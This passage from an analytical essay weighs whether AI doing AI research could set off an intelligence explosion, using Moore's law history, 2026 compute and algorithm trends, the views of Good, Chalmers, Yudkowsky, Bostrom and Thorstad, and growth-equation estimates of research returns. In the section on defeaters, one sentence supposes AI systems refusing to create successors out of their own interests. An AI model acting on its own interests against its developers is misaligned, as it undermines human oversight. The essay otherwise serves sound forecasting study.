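The growth rate stayed roughly constant because the number of researchers rose about as fast as their productivity fell. If the industry still had only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each doubling would take about 36 years at today's productivity, instead of two.

This contradicts Kurzweil's model, in which constant effort is enough for steady exponential growth. Under that model, an 18-fold rise in effort should have made chips improve 18 times as fast. Instead, the industry needed all the extra researchers to keep chips improving at the old rate. Ideas became harder to find, and companies hired more researchers because each new generation of chips sold well enough to pay for them.

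The industry also used the curve as a plan. From the 1990s, chip companies published a shared roadmap that set out how small transistors should be in each coming year and which technical problems stood in the way. They needed one because no company makes a chip alone. A firm that builds the machines for printing circuits has to start years ahead, and its work is wasted if the chemicals or the design software aren't ready when it finishes. With a shared schedule, companies can aim to be ready at the same time, and each knows how fast its rivals plan to move. If engineers aim for a doubling every two years and succeed, the record of progress will reflect the target they set.

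Kurzweil quotes a version of this explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil replies that something deeper must be at work because the growth of computing began long before the chip. He is right that a roadmap from the 1990s can't explain the progress of the 1930s, but it does help explain why progress was so regular during the years that made Moore's law famous. The roadmap would have failed if smaller transistors had been physically impossible, so Moore's law was partly a discovery about nature and partly a target that people worked to meet.

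### Chips and algorithms in 2026

Researchers try to measure the growth of two main inputs to AI, computing power and algorithms (the methods developers use to design and train a model). Growth in computing power has already slowed. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so the doubling time rose from under five months to about nine.

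Epoch AI attributes the earlier surge to the demand for computing that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but this may be chance or a lull between generations of chips, since the data do not yet include sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Four years of sixfold annual growth would multiply quarterly sales of capacity by about 1,300, compared with 39 for 2.5-fold annual growth. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a single trend of 3.3-fold growth a year for all available capacity since 2022, which hides the slowdown.

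Computing power also predicts a model's ability less well than it used to. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new standards, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. He credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

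In Kaplan's data, three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of ability still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because a later stage of training, which uses trial and error, had improved. A forecaster who tracked only the first stage would have missed this progress.

Nor do researchers agree on how fast algorithms improve. The usual measure is how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same level of ability:

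| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Reduction over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), data from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| MIRI, data from 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 4,096-fold to 216,000-fold |

The lowest figure covers only the first stage of training. The middle one comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests of ability on a single scale so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes later training and tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This measures how quickly developers can match an existing ability, which may be easier than reaching a new one. These differences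 in method explain some of the spread, but anyone extending the trend in algorithms must still choose among rates whose results differ by a factor of thousands after three years.

The trend in AI ability changed too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, while new chip capacity was growing more slowly than in 2023. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step before they answer, and a forecaster who extended the trend from 2022 would not have predicted it.

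The two inputs also depend on each other. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one. In his invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who measured only the large run might credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, although most of it would disappear without the chips needed for a run that large. Davidson thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress, and he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

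## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

The trends so far come mostly from a period when people did the research. The argument for an intelligence explosion is about what happens once machines do it, so it doesn't rest on extending any of these curves. Good stated it in three sentences in 1965. Spelled out in steps, it goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
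2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any human can.
4. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 doesn't guarantee step 5, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. Good's argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that each gain in intelligence leads to another that is not much smaller.

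The table shows how much smaller each gain can be than the one before. Every row starts with a gain of 10%, and k is each gain divided by the previous one.

| k | First three gains | Intelligence in the end (start = 1) | Rounds needed to pass 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.2 | never |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.7 | never |
| 0.95 | 10%, 9.5%, 9.0% | 7.0 | never |
| 0.99 | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | about 17,000 | 65 |
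| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | no limit | 49 |
| 1.1 | 10%, 11%, 12.1% | no limit | 20 |

Gains that shrink slowly can still add up to a great deal, but the total is extremely sensitive to k. The fifth gain is 8.1% when k is 0.95 and 9.6% when k is 0.99. These would be hard to tell apart in practice, yet the first sequence stops at seven times the starting level and the second at 17,000 times. The table is also in rounds, not years, so even knowing k exactly would not give a date.

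The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), tests the argument with a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. In the parody, a superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. The argument for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI being different, which it may be, because an engineer can give the next machine more memory or a better learning algorithm, while a teacher can't redesign a pupil's brain.

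### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already given the argument a more careful form. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

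1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise comes with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

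The second premise depends on people creating AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. The route through brain scans that Kurzweil expected could therefore have stalled at the human level without some further idea. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Machine learning produced the leading AI systems of 2026, so this premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

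Good's hidden premise reappears in the third step, where Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which corresponds to a k of at least 1. He doesn't need this to be true forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 successive increases of 10% are enough. It also needs to be true of only one kind of machine that people can build.

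Chalmers's argument requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps to create systems that have more of it, and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. This gives him a useful reply to critics who doubt that general intelligence exists or can be measured, since the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It also means that an explosion might be uneven, with programming skill improving quickly while political judgement barely improves. He leaves open how strongly such abilities are linked.

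Chalmers has little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things led Turing to the computer and the other person to nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes three sound objections. First, this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Second, some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Third, Turing's machines could not design anything themselves, so the example doesn't show that a gain carries over to the next round. In 2012, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

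The proportionality thesis is an empirical claim, so settling it requires measuring how much each generation of AI improves the work on the next, rather than analysing the concept of intelligence.

### A conclusion with conditions and no date

Chalmers sorts defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters include disasters, such as nuclear war, and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases in which someone could take the next step but doesn't. People may not want to build AI+, or may prevent others from building it. AI+ systems may also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judge that successors would be against their interests.

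Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, though he doubts that prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block the research because a rival might develop the technology first, as Vinge had argued.

Chalmers therefore concludes that superintelligence will come unless something, such as human choice, prevents it. He gives no date. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and says that the precise values are not too important. His conclusion would still follow if progress were uneven, with each machine taking a different and unpredictable time to design the next.

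### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the hidden premise as a question about how much intelligence a machine gets back when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, and describes three possible outcomes.

If k is well below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Suppose, for example, that each extra unit of ability takes ten times as much work as the last, so a thousand units of work produce 3 units of ability. If the machine adds those 3 units to the work, its ability rises only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. If k is far above 1 and the rounds are very short, the result is an explosion.

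The length of a round matters as much as k. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

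Yudkowsky expects short rounds because a machine can rewrite its software or rent more computers much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory, and he thinks it would use those options first. He also argues from human evolution that k is large. If better minds became steeply harder to make, each step in our ancestry should have taken evolution far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

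This is some evidence that no steep barrier lies just below the human level, though Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is much weaker evidence about what lies above that level. Evolution also had no feedback loop of this kind, since cleverer apes did not design their descendants' brains. Yudkowsky lists the timing of an explosion among the things we would like to know but probably can't.

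### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the same question into a rate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad gives his formula as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the machine does all the design work itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles optimization power. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes. In this example, intelligence starts at 1 and at first rises by 0.1 a year.

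| When intelligence doubles, one more unit takes | Speed of progress | Intelligence after 5 years | After 9.9 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| four times the effort | halves | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| twice the effort | stays the same | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| the same effort | doubles | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| half the effort | quadruples | 2.0 | 100 |

Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Growth is hyperbolic only in the last row, with a vertical asymptote at year 10. Bostrom uses that row's assumption and adds a constant amount of human effort. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

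Bostrom takes the assumption from Moore's law. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each added unit must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took the 18-fold rise in research that Bloom, Jones and colleagues found. The correction is fair but changes less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort needed per added transistor still fell enormously. If the research workforce had grown as fast as the chips improved, progress would presumably have sped up a great deal. The bigger weakness in Bostrom's assumption is that he treats a gain in hardware as an equal gain in intelligence.

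Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A machine that could read like a person might absorb the whole Library of Congress, or its owners could run it on many more computers. He also suggests that one missing insight might take a machine straight past the human level. Thorstad finds the first two reasons plausible but too limited to produce an explosion, and says that the third restates the hope without evidence. A comment on *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a page for an online reading group on the book, similarly argues that gains from spare hardware and unread text happen only once, and that developers have probably used them up already. The history of AI since then supports this for text, as developers now train models on vast libraries from the start, and the models got much better without jumping to superintelligence.

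### If ideas get harder to find

Thorstad points out that ideas have become harder to find in drug development and agriculture, as well as in chips. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems, not from the people who work on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

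Each improvement to AI would be harder to find than the last, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as the last. A workforce of fixed size then needs twice as long each time. But if each improvement also lets the same computers do three times as much research, the next one takes only two thirds as long as the last. Better technology no longer increases the number of human researchers, but it could increase the number of AI researchers.

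Readers made this reply, using standard models of economic growth, when discussing Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. A defender of the paper agreed that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is not a decisive obstacle, and said that Thorstad offers it as one of five reasons for doubt. So the objection doesn't refute the hidden premise, but it does mean that advocates have to show that the workforce would grow fast enough, which depends on measured returns to research.

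Another of the five reasons is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad applies this to the strong claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is right that nobody has shown this. But an intelligence explosion could matter enormously without going that far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, research would have to go 20 times as fast. That would still be extraordinary, but it requires neither infinite growth nor a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

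### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can go no faster than its slowest part allows, a point Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. A research project might take ten days, nine for thinking and programming and one for an experiment that nobody can speed up. Even if AI did the nine days' work instantly, the project would still take a day, so research would go at most ten times as fast. For research to go 20 times as fast, AI would have to speed up the parts that account for at least 95% of the time.

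One reply is that researchers can change how they do the project. In the discussion of Harris's summary, a commenter pointed out that the inputs to AI can partly replace each other. A laboratory that runs short of data can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more. Yudkowsky argues similarly that an intelligent system can look for a way around an obstacle, whereas the uranium bricks in his reactor won't push out a rod that someone inserts to slow the reaction.

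This makes bottlenecks less rigid but doesn't remove them. Better planning can reduce the number of experiments, but some questions can only be answered by experiment, and a new chip needs a factory. Thorstad notes that better hardware also depends on mining, power plants and specialised equipment, and it is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The objection is therefore stronger against an explosion within days than against one that takes years. In the example, even if research could speed up only tenfold, a century of it would still take just a decade.

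Physical limits are a different problem, because ingenuity can't get around a law of nature. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes it harder to keep them from overheating. Every intelligence explosion must therefore end. But physical limits defeat the argument only if they lie below superintelligence, which seems unlikely. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence possible. Yudkowsky calculates that physics allows thinking about a million times as fast as the brain's, even without smaller or more exotic components. At that speed, a machine could do a year of thinking in about half a minute, though speed alone wouldn't make it wiser.

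### Does intelligence keep up with computing power?

One of Thorstad's objections is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He cites Thompson and colleagues' study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly.

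The chess result depends partly on the scale. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above another is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent gets, whether both are beginners or grandmasters. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade, which is exponential. Chalmers had already noted that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

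Hardware is also only one of the inputs. Yudkowsky compares the chess computer Deep Blue, rated around 2,700, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor with about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power. Better algorithms added about 500 points despite the weaker hardware. An AI that improves algorithms could therefore make progress without exponential growth in hardware, at least until it ran out of better algorithms.

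Neither reply fully answers the objection. If each step up in research ability needs ten times the resources, the loop has to supply that tenfold increase every time or it will die out. The outcome depends on how much a small gain in ability speeds up research. If ten more points on some test double the pace, steady gains in points are enough for progress to accelerate, but if ten points raise the pace by only 1%, steady gains probably aren't enough. Test scores alone don't show how large this effect is, so Thorstad is right to ask advocates which measure of intelligence they mean.

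### One machine or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson instead sees progress as the sum of many small contributions from across the economy, with no single inventor or machine supplying more than a tiny part. He and Yudkowsky began a long debate about this in 2008. Yudkowsky roughly associates Hanson with the "combustion" outcome, in which AI takes over more and more of the economy's work and growth speeds up everywhere without one system leaving the rest behind. Yudkowsky says that Hanson had not confirmed this description.

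*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* raises a strong objection to the idea that one AI in one laboratory suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. It points out that a single project pulls ahead only if improving itself is the fastest way for it to gain ability. If the project can gain more from chips, data and tools that others make, it will go on trading with them, and its rivals will improve too.

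Hanson's view is a much weaker objection to an explosion shared by many AI systems. He himself predicted that, with machine workers, the economy could double in between a month and a year. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A company can also run many copies of one model, so comparing a single AI with billions of people understates what the model can contribute. Hanson's view therefore mainly concerns who takes part in the acceleration, and gives little reason to think it won't happen.

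He also objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak. He argued that average IQ scores had been rising by about three points per decade and that culture develops as well, so humanity might eventually reach any level of intelligence. Chalmers replied that three points per decade add up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. Chalmers's conclusion doesn't give a date, but it requires superintelligence to arrive faster than this.

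### Can a mind improve apart from its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that people solve most problems with language, tools and knowledge that others created. If he is right, a machine with a better "brain" in the same surroundings might accomplish only a little more, and improving the brain again would help even less.

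Three of Chalmers's critics had related worries that AI would lack human understanding, a body or a culture. He answered that if these things matter, people can supply them by giving an AI a robot body and placing it among other intelligent systems, or by simulating an entire environment for it. Today's models already have some of what Chollet describes. They learn from what people have written, use software tools and work in teams with other AI systems. An improving AI would also improve its surroundings, because each generation could leave better tools and records for the next.

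Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, which Thorstad mentions as one possible measure for this debate. However, even a very efficient learner needs some experience of a new task, and how quickly it gets that experience depends on the task. A program can run thousands of times in an hour, while it may take months to see whether a drug works in a patient. An AI could therefore become far better than people at programming while its progress in medicine was still limited by how long drug trials take.

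## What decides whether AI research done by AI speeds up or slows down?

An intelligence explosion requires research effort to grow faster than the problems get harder. Researchers usually study this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in a whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, as do most other studies on the subject.

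### The growth equation

In one common notation, the equation is:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. When A doubles, half as many chips can train an equally good model. The left side is the speed at which A rises, E is research effort, and c is a constant. Two other constants describe how research works:

- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 62% faster, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
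- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly percentage gain halves whenever software efficiency doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire. Growth is steady when the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. The ratio λ/β is called the returns ratio, r. Doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

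Now suppose that AI takes over all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, then λ is larger than β and every improvement makes software grow faster. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down but never stops.

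The constant c does not affect this test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with its own model, in which more productive research speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. A company could make very rapid progress with r below 1, so rapid progress alone is not evidence that an explosion has begun.

The letter r can stand for the returns ratio, λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β in his paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1 and they are equal when β is 1. But if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

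### Two worked cases

Suppose that λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39, and that software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over the research. Growth speeds up at once, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 / (0.39 × ln 2), or about 16.6 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency.

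A λ above 1 is unusual, because it means that doubling the effort more than doubles the speed of progress. Adding researchers would rarely achieve that, but it could happen if better software also made each AI researcher more intelligent.

In the other case, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−0.2). By the time software efficiency has risen 32-fold, the growth rate has halved, since 32^0.2 is 2. The table shows how long it takes to reach each level if all cases start at the same speed.

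| Rise in software efficiency | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 32-fold | 12.3 months | 22.5 months | 32.5 months |
| 1,024-fold | 15.5 months | 45 months | 8.1 years |
| about a million-fold | 16.6 months | 7.5 years | 41 years |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart during the first doubling, and someone watching only the pace of progress would need about a year to see a clear difference. Even in the slowing case, software becomes about 2,300 times as efficient in ten years.

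The returns ratio also doesn't determine a date. If λ and β are both half as large as in the first case, r is still 1.39, but the formula reaches infinity after 33 months instead of 16.6. Progress is smooth in the equation, but in practice a new model takes months to train and discoveries come at irregular intervals.

### Estimating the returns ratio

AI does not yet do all of the research, so researchers estimate r from research done by people. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field. They found that software efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put r above 1. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program of a given quality fell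 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

Their range for r is wide. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research group that published their report, gives it as 0.5 to 2 after an allowance for limited computing power. The note also lists Epoch AI's estimates for particular kinds of software:

| Kind of software | r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
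| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 |

These figures cover only efficiency, meaning the same result for less computing power. Software research also produces abilities that no earlier system had, which should raise r. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden later tried to account for both this and the shortage of computing power for experiments, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow down sharply at the lower end of that range and accelerate explosively at the upper end.

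*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains why the range is so wide. Ho and Whitfill first measured effort by the number of published papers, which gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though all were very uncertain. But counting papers in one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others. Today's language models, for example, connect their layers in a way that draws heavily on computer vision research.

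Ho and Whitfill's other approach uses growth at OpenAI after 2022. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew about 3-fold across the field. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Research effort therefore grew at ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96. This is just below the threshold, but the estimate leaves out academic research. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

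The estimate is even more sensitive to how fast software improves. Using the same figure for effort, but different published rates of software progress, gives:

| Software efficiency grows each year | r |
| --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 |

The 60-fold rate is the top of MIRI's range for catching up with an existing ability, so it probably overstates progress at the frontier. Some of the higher rates also cover periods when effort may have grown faster than 1.15. Still, assuming a 6-fold rate instead of a 3-fold rate changes the loop from one that slows down to one that explodes.

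In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (GovAI, 2026). According to Dong Jing's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If AI did all of the research and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast in about 1.5 years.

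The simple equation gives a similar answer, with growth ten times as fast after 15 months when r is 1.39. But that agreement doesn't make the estimate of r more reliable, since both calculations start from an r above 1. The authors' prominence doesn't help much either, because the estimate relies on the same kind of historical record used by Ho and Whitfill, who found r too uncertain to say whether it is above or below 1.

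Another problem is that the equation covers only the number of AI researchers a company can run, while most people who expect an explosion think those researchers will also become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. If greater intelligence helps research much more than greater numbers do, the usual estimates of r are too low. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than software efficiency, which would make the estimates too high.

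### Is the loop already strong enough?

AI did only part of the research in 2026, so its progress fed back more weakly than the equation for full automation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this partial loop is. They multiply three numbers:

- the returns ratio, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year;
- the gain in AI ability from better software, which is about 7 points on Epoch AI's index of ability for each tripling;
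- the extra research effort that each point on the index brings.

If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. With the first two numbers fixed, the loop passes this threshold if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to pass the threshold, switching models would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

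To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be even lower. They also expect the gain per point to rise, because more capable models can do more of the work.

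This is the most direct test so far, but its result depends on the returns ratio, r, which is uncertain. If r were 1.9, the top of the range in Chan's paper, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point and the loop would barely exceed it. The effort estimate may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has been growing much faster than assumed, the same software progress implies a lower r.

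As AI gets better, it can do more research on each chip and take over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects. It assumes that research tasks complement one another, so more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. The work still left to people therefore limits how fast research can go, and AI can raise that limit only by taking over more of the work, not by becoming more efficient.

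AI may also take over some kinds of improvement long before others. Suppose two programs each use half of a system's computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Making that program ten times as efficient makes the whole system about 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the system more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

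They also think an acceleration could be limited to tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Software efficiency could then pass the threshold while the wider economy changed much more slowly.

### Experiments need computing power

The simple equation assumes that AI researchers can replace every input to research. But an AI laboratory also has to test its ideas, and tests need chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

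How serious this is depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a lack of computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the lack of experiments eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require in each case, with a fixed number of chips:

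| Can thinking replace experiments? | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Easily (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Partly (σ equal to 1) | r multiplied by the weight of thinking in research must be above 1 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle case, where thinking has a third of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, r has to be above 3. The top of the range in Chan's paper, 1.9, is too low. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last row fairly implausible because, if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

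To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. They estimated σ at 2.58, so the computing bottleneck seemed weak.

They then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. On this assumption, σ came out at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

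So the same data support both an explosion and no explosion. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used to train models. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Both researchers later contributed to Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

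In reply to the computing objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have reduced the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments each year. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But if useful experiments have to be as large as the latest models, better algorithms don't let developers run more of them. Developers would use the more efficient software to train a more capable model on the same chips, and a full-scale experiment would still take up the same share of those chips.

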